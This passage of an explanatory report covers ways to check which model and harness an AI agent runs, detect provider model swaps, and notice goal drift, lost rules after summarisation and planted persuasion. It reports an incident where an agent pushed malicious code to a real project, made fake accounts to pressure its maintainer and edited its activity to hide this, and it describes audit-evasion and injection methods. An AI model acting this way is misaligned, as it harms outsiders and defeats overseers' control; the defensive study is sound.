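A later study, *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of the harness more clearly. Six agents each ran 30 times on a test website, and a classifier that examined their behaviour on the page told all six apart without a mistake. Three of them (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences among those three must come from the rest of the agent.

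The perfect score may partly reflect the design of the site. Four of the six agents skipped its last page in every run, and the classifier's input included the pages each agent visited. Kang and colleagues also didn't test new versions of the agents. Request timing alone gave an F1 of 0.85 on complete sessions but only about 0.3 early in a visit. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a similar slow start.

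Recognizing the harness could help the bank detect the 09:40 theft if the intruder uses the stolen token with a simple script, because the visitor would no longer behave like the company's agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes a classifier that sorted 600 test visits to a shopping site into humans, scripts and language-model agents without error, although only 24 of the visits were human. According to the paper, a script that can reproduce an agent's signals could get through. An intruder who runs a copy of the company's agent would also have the same fingerprint as the original.

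### Using the harness's own log

The accounts agent may never open a web page, since many payment services accept requests directly from software. In that case, the company can look for habits in the harness's log of tool calls. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, did this for ten coding agents fixing software bugs. Oderinwale reduced each log to a sequence of actions, such as searching, reading a file, editing and running a test, and looked for characteristic patterns. For example, about 60% of the Claude 4 agent's transitions between actions were from reading one file to reading another.

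The method attributed 85.7% of unseen logs to the right agent, whereas guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Accuracy hardly changed on software problems that were absent from the training data, although all the problems involved the same general kind of work. Three of the ten agents each used a harness that no other agent used, which made them easier to identify. Within a shared harness, the older models GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were the hardest to tell apart, with an F1 of 0.20 to 0.30.

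Oderinwale also measured how far apart the agents' habits were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the shares of each action in two agents' logs, and *H* is entropy, a measure of how varied a set of actions is, then

JSD(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*)

The divergence is 0 for identical habits and 1 for habits with nothing in common. It was 0.533 for one model in two harnesses and 0.518 for different generations of the same model family in the same harness. The company couldn't tell a new harness from a new generation of model by the size of the change alone.

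The divergence was only 0.250 between a model and a smaller one trained on its logs. A provider that wanted to save money without being noticed might choose this kind of replacement. Two versions of one model can be closer still. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compared two differently trained variants of a model and found a divergence of at most 0.0029 within any harness, against 0.17 to 0.35 between harnesses. These figures cover only how often the agents took each action, so the order of the actions might reveal more. But a provider could probably retrain a model slightly without visibly changing the frequencies.

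*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) warns that effects of the harness can be mistaken for signs of which model is running, so its method gives the agent predefined coding tasks instead of waiting for suitable evidence to turn up.

### Any website can run the same check

Lugoloobi and colleagues present their findings mainly as a security risk. A page script can identify a visiting model without sending it any questions, and the visitor gets no sign of this. The site's operator could then choose hidden instructions known to work on that model and show them only to that visitor. An auditor who inspected the site with a different model would find nothing wrong. An operator could also serve confusing pages that make an expensive model generate more text at its user's cost, or refuse service to a competitor's model. The researchers describe these attacks but didn't carry them out.

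The method is cheap enough for many attackers. Collecting the main set of sessions took about three days and cost $2,890 in commercial model fees. Less than a third of the training sessions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full set, and retraining takes about three seconds. An attacker would still have to work out which visitors are agents before identifying their models, and would need samples from the harnesses that visit the site.

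Sites already treat agents differently, mostly based on the name an agent declares. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that 74% of leading websites gave OpenAI's ChatGPT-User the same page as an ordinary browser, 5% gave it an altered page and 21% refused it. Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents they tested, Manus, which is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves.

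Behavioural checks are becoming ordinary commercial products. In *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (July 2026), Cloudflare announced a page script that evaluates a visitor's behaviour throughout a session and can recheck the visitor's clearance when that behaviour changes. The script detects bots and doesn't claim to identify models, but it collects evidence in the same place, the web page. Elmore and Wolters write in *Introducing Precursor* that Cloudflare's network reaches more than 20% of the web.

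An eavesdropper on the network can recognize agents and their models without a page script. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) shows that agents leave recognizable patterns in the size and timing of encrypted traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an F1 of 0.866 for recognizing agents from this traffic, and an accuracy of 97.7%, averaged over the candidates, for recognizing models.

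The regular habits that help the company verify its agent also help every site the agent visits recognize the model. The company could add a random delay just before each action leaves the harness. Websites could then no longer rely on timing until they retrained their classifiers, but the company could still run its own check on the log from before the delays.

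## Testing the model's identity with set tasks

A company can check which model an agent is running by giving the model prepared tasks and comparing the results with those of the genuine model. In passive traces of the agent's ordinary work, a new prompt or a new kind of work can look like a new model. Prepared tasks avoid this problem because the tester can keep them the same. But a prepared task is an extra request, and the provider might handle it differently from the agent's real ones.

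### Evidence that providers swap models

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites two audits of commercial endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection point for one model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints advertised as serving Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 because their answers differed statistically from those of the genuine model. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (March 2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 17 services that resell access to leading models. They tested eight models from each of three resellers, and 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) failed the identity check. In one case, the model sold as GPT-5 was GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

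Neither audit sampled the whole market, and the second concentrated on resellers, where fraud is probably more common. Both also relied on comparing text, which can make an honest provider look dishonest. Still, an extra prompt or a technical quirk is unlikely to explain a swap as large as GPT-5 for GLM-4-9B.

Asking a model to name itself is a nearly useless test of its identity. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models ten times each, and only 8% of the answers identified the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini all ten times.

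### Choosing between equivalent tools

AgentProv, published in August 2026, tests which tool a model picks when several would do the same job. Training for tool use seems to leave each model with its own preferences. Some services return only the tool request when a model calls a tool, so the test can also work when the model's text is hidden.

Suppose the accounts agent is meant to run on GPT-5.4, and the company suspects that its provider is serving something cheaper. The company would proceed as follows:

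1. It prepares 20 templates. Each contains a neutral request, such as scheduling a team meeting for Thursday, and several tools that could fulfil it. The tools have different names but equivalent descriptions.
2. It sends each template 50 times to a trusted copy of GPT-5.4 and 50 times to the suspect endpoint, shuffling the order of the tools each time.
3. It records which tool the model chose. Choosing no tool and producing a malformed request count as separate outcomes.
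4. It calculates each outcome's share of the 1,000 answers from each endpoint. These shares form a frequency vector, which is the endpoint's fingerprint.
5. It adds up the squared differences between the two vectors to get a distance, *T*.
6. It uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain a distance that large.

If *r*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>i</sub> are the shares of outcome *i* from the reference and the suspect, then

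*T* = Σ (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>i</sub>)²

For a small example, take one template with two tools, A and B. The genuine model chooses A in 40 of 50 trials and the suspect chooses it in 25. Their vectors are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), so

*T* = (0.8 − 0.5)² + (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.18

The permutation test assumes that both endpoints run the same model, in which case it shouldn't matter which endpoint produced which answer. The company pools the 100 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 50 and recalculates *T*, repeating this 1,000 times. In this example, at least 95% of the shuffles would give a *T* of about 0.065 or less, and fewer than one in 200 would reach 0.18, so the suspect fails. If the suspect had chosen A 36 times, *T* would have been 0.013, which could easily happen by chance.

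The full test shuffles the answers separately within each template. It also divides every count by 1,000 instead of 50, so the same difference in one of 20 templates would add only 0.00045 to *T*. The published distances are therefore very small and are meaningful only when compared with those from the shuffled answers.

Wang and colleagues tried the test on 36 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. It distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and accepted all 36 comparisons of a model with itself. With no errors in 36 trials, the actual false rejection rate could still be as high as about 8%, though the test is designed to keep it at 5% or below. The test also distinguished every pair among nine OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini.

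The number of queries can be much smaller if the company accepts some missed substitutions:

| Templates | Answers per template | Queries to the suspect | Different pairs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 65.56% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 91.90% |
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 98.89% |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 99.84% |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 100% |

With 100 queries, asking 10 questions 10 times each is much better than asking 20 questions 5 times each. Even the full test costs well under $1 per endpoint at typical prices, according to Wang and colleagues.

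A provider can also save money by compressing the genuine model, storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization). AgentProv accepted two models compressed to 8 bits per weight, but accepted only one of them at 4 bits. The company would have to decide whether a compressed GPT-5.4 is still the model it authorized, since the test won't answer this consistently.

The test requires a trustworthy reference. For an open-weight model, the company can run its own copy. For a closed model bought through a reseller, it can query the developer's official service. But if the accounts agent already uses the official service, the company has no independent reference. It could instead save answers when it approves the agent and compare later answers with those. This would reveal a change since the approval, but not whether the provider was honest to begin with.

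### When an honest provider fails the test

Providers often add their own instructions to a customer's request. Wang and colleagues looked for this on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. They compared the input length each provider reported with the length they had calculated themselves. The reported length didn't match the model's official format on 44% of 75 endpoints, and some of those endpoints were adding hidden prompts.

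A hidden prompt changes the wording of a model's answers without changing its weights. Model Equality Testing (MET) compares completions character by character, so it responds to such changes. So does RUT, a newer test that measures how a reference model would rank each word of an answer. Wang and colleagues took five small models, added three different system prompts to each and tested them against their unmodified versions. Every rejection was a mistake, because the weights were identical:

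| Test | False rejections with three simple prompts | False rejections with a safety policy or agent instructions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProv | 1 of 15 (7%) | 2 of 12 |
| MET | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 12 |
| RUT | 8 of 15 (53%) | 12 of 12 |

One of the three simple prompts was a single space, and even that made MET reject three of the five models.

The last column comes from a further experiment with six models, and both of AgentProv's mistakes there involved the agent instructions. Over the two experiments its false rejection rate was 3 in 27, or 11%. That is still far better than the text tests, but 7% is probably too optimistic for an agent with a long prompt. The company could reduce the problem by giving the reference and the suspect the same instructions, although it can't do this for instructions the provider adds secretly.

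These results make the first market audit harder to interpret. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used MET, so some of the 11 endpoints they flagged may have been running the right model with an extra prompt. On nine live OpenRouter endpoints, MET rejected eight and AgentProv rejected two. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right. AgentProv also accepted all nine OpenAI models when it compared OpenRouter's versions with the official ones, so a resold model hasn't necessarily been swapped.

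MET's rejections can still be useful, because a hidden prompt changes the agent's configuration and a company might want to know about it. If MET rejects an endpoint that AgentProv accepts, an added prompt is a reasonable first guess, and the reported input length may confirm it.

### Six small coding jobs

AgentProv examines single decisions made outside the agent's harness. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* describes LIDAR, a test that makes a coding agent do complete jobs in its usual harness. Each job comes in two versions:

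- The agent fixes a small bug. In the second version, the instructions also require it to run the tests before finishing.
- The agent runs a set of tests and fixes a bug. In the second version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- The agent changes how a program handles usernames. In the second version, one of the supplied tests contradicts the instructions.

The agent does all six jobs in fresh sessions, and the six jobs together make one sample. Software converts the sample into 272 numbers that describe, for example, whether the agent checked its work after the last edit or investigated an error before retrying. In one round of the first job, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 also reread the file after editing, and MiniMax M3 looked for related code and ran the tests.

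The researchers collected 15 samples, or 90 runs, from each model in each harness as references. They used 24 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The table also gives the results of an open-set test, in which the references covered only 16 models and four models were new to the system:

| Harness | Correct choice among 24 known models | Known models correctly identified and accepted (open set) | Unknown models accepted (open set) |
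|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.39% | 75.83% | 15.00% |
| OpenHands | 98.89% | 70.83% | 11.67% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.30% | 72.96% | 12.33% |

The researchers chose LIDAR's features and settings using OpenCode and OpenHands, then applied them unchanged to mini-swe-agent. LIDAR's 96.30% on mini-swe-agent is therefore good evidence that the method carries over to another harness if someone collects new references for that harness. MET scored only 66.67% on mini-swe-agent.

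The open-set results are much worse. If a company used LIDAR at this threshold to check its own agent, between 24% and 29% of samples from the genuine model would fail because LIDAR would label them as unknown or attribute them to another model. With a different calibration, LIDAR accepted only 2.5% of samples from unknown models, but it correctly accepted only 58.75% of samples from known ones.

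The false acceptance figures probably overstate the danger for a single company. An unknown model counts as accepted if LIDAR matches it with any of the 16 known models, but a company that expects GPT-5.4 would be fooled only if the match were GPT-5.4. On the other hand, the test used only four unknown models, all from families represented among the known models.

The jobs also suit coding agents better than an accounts agent, whose harness may be unable to run code. The accounts agent's developer could write equivalent jobs with test invoices, such as one where the bank's service fails temporarily or an order contradicts the payment rules, but someone would then have to measure the error rates again.

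### Copying a string that breaks the tool

AgentTrace (October 2026) examines how a model recovers from a technical mistake. The tester asks the agent to copy a string that is hard to reproduce, such as one with an invisible character, into a tool request. Models split text differently before processing it, and some are more likely to produce a request that the tool's software rejects. The harness then returns the error, and the model tries again.

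Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, found that the first failure alone couldn't distinguish two Llama models that divide text identically. The order of the repairs was more informative, since the smaller Llama tended to shorten the string and fail again, while the larger one usually corrected the formatting. Using both signals, the system identified the model 65.2% of the time with one string, 92.8% with ten and 96.0% with fifty, even when a prompt told every substitute model to claim to be GPT-4o.

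These figures come from six models, all released in 2024, and the right answer was always one of the six. The method relies on models making formatting errors, which newer models presumably do less often. It also needs a strict tool and a harness that reports errors back to the model. A harness that cleans up requests before sending them could remove much of the evidence.

### Questions that a service asks during the task

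An outside service can't send a thousand test queries to a visiting agent's model. CAPTA, published in November 2026, works within this limit by imitating a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Before handling an agent's request, the service asks it multiple-choice questions with no correct answer. Asked to choose a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 picked blue in all 20 trials, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always picked red.

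Yan and colleagues improved the questions by removing options that every model chose. Asked to choose a shape for a board game token, four models all picked the meeple, a small wooden figure. Without that option, they mostly chose a knight, a thimble, a cone and a car respectively.

To identify a model, the service compares the agent's answers with about 50 earlier answers from each candidate. It estimates the probability that a candidate picks a particular option as

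(times it picked the option + 1) / (number of trials + number of options)

The added 1 prevents a single unusual answer from ruling a model out. If a candidate picked blue in all 50 trials with seven colours on offer, its estimated probability of picking blue is 51/57, or 89%. For a candidate that never picked blue, it is 1/57, or 1.8%. A blue answer is therefore 51 times as likely from the first candidate as from the second. The service multiplies each candidate's probabilities across all the questions and chooses the candidate with the highest result.

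When the researchers queried models directly, a set of ten questions identified the correct model among 25 candidates 99.0% of the time. They then tested seven of the models in four real agents that were fetching a weather report. Average accuracy was 94.1% after one set and 99.7% after three. Accuracy was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 in the OpenClaw agent, at 67.1% after one set and 96.5% after three. OpenClaw warns its model that outside content is untrusted, and the researchers think this warning altered the model's choices.

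The agent's task also affected some answers. In a neutral setting, MiniMax-M3 most often chose a dinosaur exhibit for a museum, but while looking up flights it usually chose a space exhibit. Over ten questions, such shifts lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when the researchers used references from the neutral setting. By contrast, a new shopping procedure more than halved the score of the passive classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested.

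CAPTA also did fairly well against models it had no references for. In a test with 20 known models and five unknown ones, it used 30 questions and correctly identified 94.7% of known models and rejected 89.9% of unknown ones. With a more lenient threshold, the figures were 98.6% and 79.7%. These results are better than LIDAR's open-set results, but CAPTA queried the models directly in this test, without the complications of a harness.

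Answering 10 to 30 questions costs between $0.046 and $0.14, not counting the agent's existing prompt and history. Yan and colleagues, like Lugoloobi and colleagues, present their method mainly as a risk to agents. However, the bank in the accounts example could use the same questions for a legitimate check before accepting a payment.

### Writing samples from an attacker's agent

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, collect similar evidence from agents breaking into computer systems. Their decoy services offer something an attacker wants, such as credentials, but first require the agent to name its model and write a short explanation, as a real company's change-approval system might. The explanation provides a sample of the model's writing style.

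A rule that used the model's declared name if it looked valid, and its writing style otherwise, picked the right model out of 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys. Most of this accuracy came from the names, as writing style alone was right only 45% to 54% of the time.

The researchers then told six models to give a false name. Accuracy fell from 95% to 8% when models were identified by declared name, but only from 81% to 77% when they were identified by writing style. Style did better here than in the main test, but this experiment covered fewer models and only one kind of attack. The combined rule also fell to 8% because it accepted any plausible name. A service that expects deception should therefore use the name only as a claim to check against the writing.

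Another decoy identifies the harness. Harnesses differ in whether they hide passwords from the model, how long they let a command run and whether they carry out several tool calls at once. A service can infer these differences from the requests it receives, for example by delaying a reply and noting when the caller stops waiting. This method picked the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. It might expose the 09:40 token thief if his harness differs from the company's.

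A payment service could also require a written reason for every unusual payment and gradually build a sample of the agent's style, without setting an artificial test. Identifying a model by its style is about 50% accurate among 15 models, so the result could support another check but shouldn't block a payment by itself.

### Providers that prepare for the test

A provider that knows how an audit works can tune a cheaper model to pass it, as Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) show in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*.

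The simplest defence is to keep some of the templates secret. Wang and colleagues tested a substitute tuned to imitate the genuine model on 48 templates. It passed on those but failed on 12 it hadn't been tuned on. They recommend scoring a private set of templates separately and replacing it regularly, which is easy because the templates are ordinary tool-use requests. Merely instructing a cheaper model to behave like the genuine one didn't work, even with examples of the genuine model's choices.

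A larger test also helps. Zhang and colleagues' tuned models often passed small audits, but a text-based audit with 1,000 answers rejected all of them. The researchers call an audit of that size impractical for frequent use. That seems too pessimistic if AgentProv's 1,000 queries cost less than a dollar, at least for a company that audits once a day.

Secret questions don't reliably catch a provider that swaps the model for only some requests. Wang and colleagues simulated a provider that served GPT-5.4 for a random share of requests and GPT-5.4-mini for the rest. AgentProv detected the mixture when 30% of the answers were genuine but missed it at 40%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it missed the mixture at 50%. Paying for that much genuine service reduces the provider's profit from cheating, but the customer still gets the cheaper model for half or more of the work.

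A passed test is evidence only about the requests tested. The provider might use the cheaper model only at busy times or for long conversations, or it might recognize test questions and send them to the genuine model. The company can make such substitution harder to hide by testing at irregular times, from the agent's own account, and with requests that resemble its normal work. Attestation is a stronger alternative where the provider offers it.

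### Beside the task or inside it

AgentProv can run while the accounts agent is working, because the company can send unrelated queries through the same account without disturbing the harness's record of the task. If the provider swaps the model at 10:15 for all of the company's requests, an audit at 10:20 should detect the change. At two seconds per query and 20 queries at a time, 1,000 queries would take under two minutes, if the provider allows that rate.

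The company should send each audit's queries in a short burst. If it spread them evenly from 09:00 to 13:00 and the provider swapped the model at 11:00, half of the answers would still come from the original model. AgentProv missed both of the simulated swaps in which half of the answers were genuine. Even a quick audit runs alongside the task and checks only requests sent at about the same time as the task's own.

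LIDAR should also run alongside the task rather than inside it, because its six jobs need fresh sessions. The paper suggests repeating them periodically or on demand. AgentTrace could in principle run inside a live session, but deliberately causing errors in an agent that can pay suppliers seems unwise.

CAPTA is the most plausible live check because the researchers tested it in the middle of real agents' tasks. It needs only one short exchange, and the answers come from whichever model is handling the task at that moment. However, it relies on the agent answering odd questions from an outside service. None of the 28 combinations of agent and model refused to answer or issued a security warning. That is convenient for the bank, but a company worried about prompt injection would probably prefer a more cautious agent.

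The company could avoid this by having its own harness copy the record of the task, add a question at the end, send the copy to the model and then discard the answer. The model would receive the question with the task's real context, and the original record would stay unchanged. None of these papers tests this arrangement. The context might shift the model's preferences more than the weather and flight tasks did, and a long record would make each question more expensive.

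Because false alarms add up, a failed test of any kind is a better reason to investigate than to cancel the agent's authority. While the company repeats the test with new questions, the harness could hold the accounts agent's payments but let it keep matching invoices, which does little harm if the model is the wrong one.

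## Noticing that the same agent has changed course

An agent can pass every identity check and still be doing something its user never asked for, as when the accounts agent obeys the hidden text at 11:30. Such a change can come from planted text or from drift, in which an agent departs from its instructions as the record of its task grows. Sometimes the agent keeps its assigned goal but pursues it by means its user would have forbidden. These changes leave different traces, so a detector that works for one may be useless for another.

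### Drift over a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as maximizing profit. The models then received news articles and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but never ordered them to switch. The drift score compares an agent's behaviour with and without this pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its available budget into stocks that suit its goal without the pressure, and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

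All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted to some extent. When the goal was profit and the prompt only stated that goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Scores were significantly lower when a firmer prompt told the model to ignore emissions completely.

Newer models do much better on this test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then gave each model the task record of GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, and had it take over the task. Several models that had resisted the pressure when working alone now continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. In a similar test set in a hospital emergency room, the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting.

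This matters whenever a provider or company replaces a model during a task. The new model receives the old one's record, so even a better model may carry forward the old one's mistakes.

Menon and colleagues also changed the system prompt halfway through a run, from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. If the accounts agent behaved like this after the 10:50 edit, a hash of its instructions would match the new prompt even though the agent was still following the old one.

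### Rules that disappear from the summary

Long tasks have another weakness, which can appear even without pressure. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, usually written by the model itself. This is called compaction. The summary may help the agent continue its work but omit a rule about how to do it.

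Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this with seven models and nine rules, such as a spending limit and a ban on emailing outsiders. Each agent received a rule, did unrelated work and then got a request that would break the rule. With the full record in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of trials, and the two worst, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, did so in 59%. The summaries had a tight word limit, so a harness that allows longer summaries would probably lose fewer rules.

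There is good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. Agents broke the rule in 38% of 315 trials when the summary omitted it, and in none of 90 trials when the summary kept it. The outcome also depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it continued from its own summaries, but in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's.

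Where the rule is stored makes a large difference too. In Chen's tests, violations rose by 50 percentage points after compaction if the rule came from a user's message and by 45 if it came from memory. They didn't rise if the rule was in the system prompt, which harnesses usually don't compact. The accounts agent's $5,000 limit is therefore fairly safe in its system prompt. But if the finance manager tells the agent at 09:30 not to pay one supplier before Friday, compaction could remove that instruction by noon.

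*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses in longer coding tasks. The prompt contained three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted about one of them on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

In 44 coding sessions with real users, compaction lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover the requirements by rereading its own files, but the instructions about what to leave alone often exist only in the conversation. A company that judged its agent by finished work might therefore not notice that they were lost.

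An agent that loses a rule doesn't always break it. In the coding tasks, cheating began before the first compaction, so compaction can't have started it. But *The Missing Boundary* (2026) agrees with Chen that the content of the summary is decisive. Agents exceeded their permitted limits in none of the trials where the summary kept the constraints, and in 87% of those where it left them out.

The harness can remedy this by storing the rules separately and adding them back after every compaction. In Chen's main test, this reduced violations to zero and took only about 47 tokens (words or parts of words), although Chen also reports cases where a simple version fails. Since the harness can detect exactly when compaction happens, it makes little sense to wait for the agent's behaviour to reveal a missing rule.

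### Planted text that doesn't look like an order

Prompt injection can use a hidden command, like the one in the 11:30 invoice, but planted text can also persuade an agent. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row under a rule in the system prompt, and added code comments that argued against the rule. Some comments looked like friendly tips from a colleague and others like warnings from auditors.

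In one experiment, the agent's rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check, and the comments contained arguments that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request was breaking it in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the same rule. The agents were generally more likely to break a rule when the comments appealed to security or privacy, but Grok Code Fast 1 also broke rules when the comments opposed protecting users' data.

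Injection and drift overlap in these results, because the text was planted but worked better as it accumulated. A filter that looks for commands might pass every comment, since many only offer information or advice.

An attacker can also target the summary. In Chen's tests, text from a tool told the summarizer to leave the rule out. The overall violation rate with this attack was 28%, about the same as the 30% from ordinary compaction. The average conceals large differences between models:

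| Model | Violations after ordinary compaction | Violations after planted text targets the summary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 41% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 22% |

Each figure comes from only 27 trials, so small differences mean little. Some models may have ignored the planted instruction, or even become more careful because of it. When Chen optimized the wording, however, the attack worked against every model, and its success rate against one of them rose from 0% to 65%. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe against an attacker who can keep trying.

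Huang and colleagues describe planted instructions that lie dormant in an agent's long-term memory until some event triggers them. If the accounts agent saved such an instruction in March and obeyed it in June, a detector that examined only the June invoice would find nothing wrong with it.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

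In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left public messages for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

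Checks on the credential, the model or the code would not have flagged a problem. AISI had chosen the models, started the runs and deliberately allowed internet access. No attacker had planted an instruction, and the agent was still trying to solve the challenge it had been given.

The limits of that challenge were less clear. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering, and faulty prompts in some runs implied that no solution existed within the intended scope. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even with the correct instructions.

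The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, the anonymizing network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. This crude check on network traffic caught the behaviour, but up to three days after it began. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation while it ran, and has since begun to introduce one.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. They took the record just before the attack and edited its summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

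With about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with 16 it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Chen's agents, by contrast, never broke a rule that was still in view.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. So if a harness periodically sent the accounts agent the question "Are you still acting within your instructions?", the agent could give a correct and reassuring description of the rules when it was about to break them.

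A larger test used 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The newer Anthropic models look much safer, but they also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its figure hard to interpret too. All of these were hacking tasks, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an accounts agent would choose a harmful shortcut.

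### Departures from a profile of tool use

One kind of detector compares the agent's tool calls with a profile of its normal work. The company might record which tools the accounts agent uses, in what order and with what arguments, and then mark each later call as normal or off-pattern. A single odd call means little, so the detector needs a way to add up the evidence. The cumulative-sum rule, which statisticians developed to monitor factory production, does this with one running total:

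*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *x*<sub>t</sub> − *k*)

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if call number *t* is off-pattern and 0 if it is normal, and *k* is an allowance for occasional off-pattern calls. The detector raises an alarm when the total, *S*<sub>t</sub>, exceeds a limit, *h*. Suppose *k* = 0.1 and *h* = 2. Each off-pattern call adds 0.9 to the total and each normal call subtracts 0.1, but the total never falls below zero. Three off-pattern calls in a row raise it from zero to 0.9, 1.8 and then 2.7, which triggers an alarm. If every tenth call is off-pattern, the total rises to 0.9, returns to zero over the next nine calls and never triggers an alarm.

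Real oddities don't arrive on schedule. If each call has an independent 10% chance of being off-pattern, three of them will soon fall close together by chance. The average waiting time for an alarm follows from the rule:

| Chance that a call is off-pattern | Average number of calls before an alarm | Time at one call every two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35,700 | 20 hours |
| 2% | 4,560 | 2.5 hours |
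| 10% | 66 | 2 minutes |
| 30% | 11 | 22 seconds |
| 50% | 6 | 12 seconds |

With these settings, the detector is useful only if the agent's normal work is very regular. At 2%, the company would get one or two false alarms between 09:00 and 13:00. Raising *h* to 4 would reduce false alarms by requiring five off-pattern calls in a row instead of three, but an agent that had really changed course would have longer to do damage. Off-pattern calls in real work also tend to cluster, so false alarms would be more frequent than the table suggests.

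The rule is good at detecting a lasting change in how an agent works, but bad at detecting a single wrong payment. When the hidden text redirects an invoice, the accounts agent calls the usual payment tool at the usual point in its work. If the profile ignores account numbers, *x* is 0. If it includes them, the new account adds 0.9, which still doesn't trigger the detector. A company concerned about new payees should check for them directly.

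Profiles are also unreliable when an agent has a legitimate reason to change its behaviour. Suppose the delivery database goes down at 11:00 and the accounts agent looks for confirmations in the company's email instead. It is now using a different tool, working in a different order, and reading documents it doesn't normally open. If an attacker had sent the agent to search the email, the log would look much the same. The two cases differ in the reason for the search, which a count of tool calls doesn't record.

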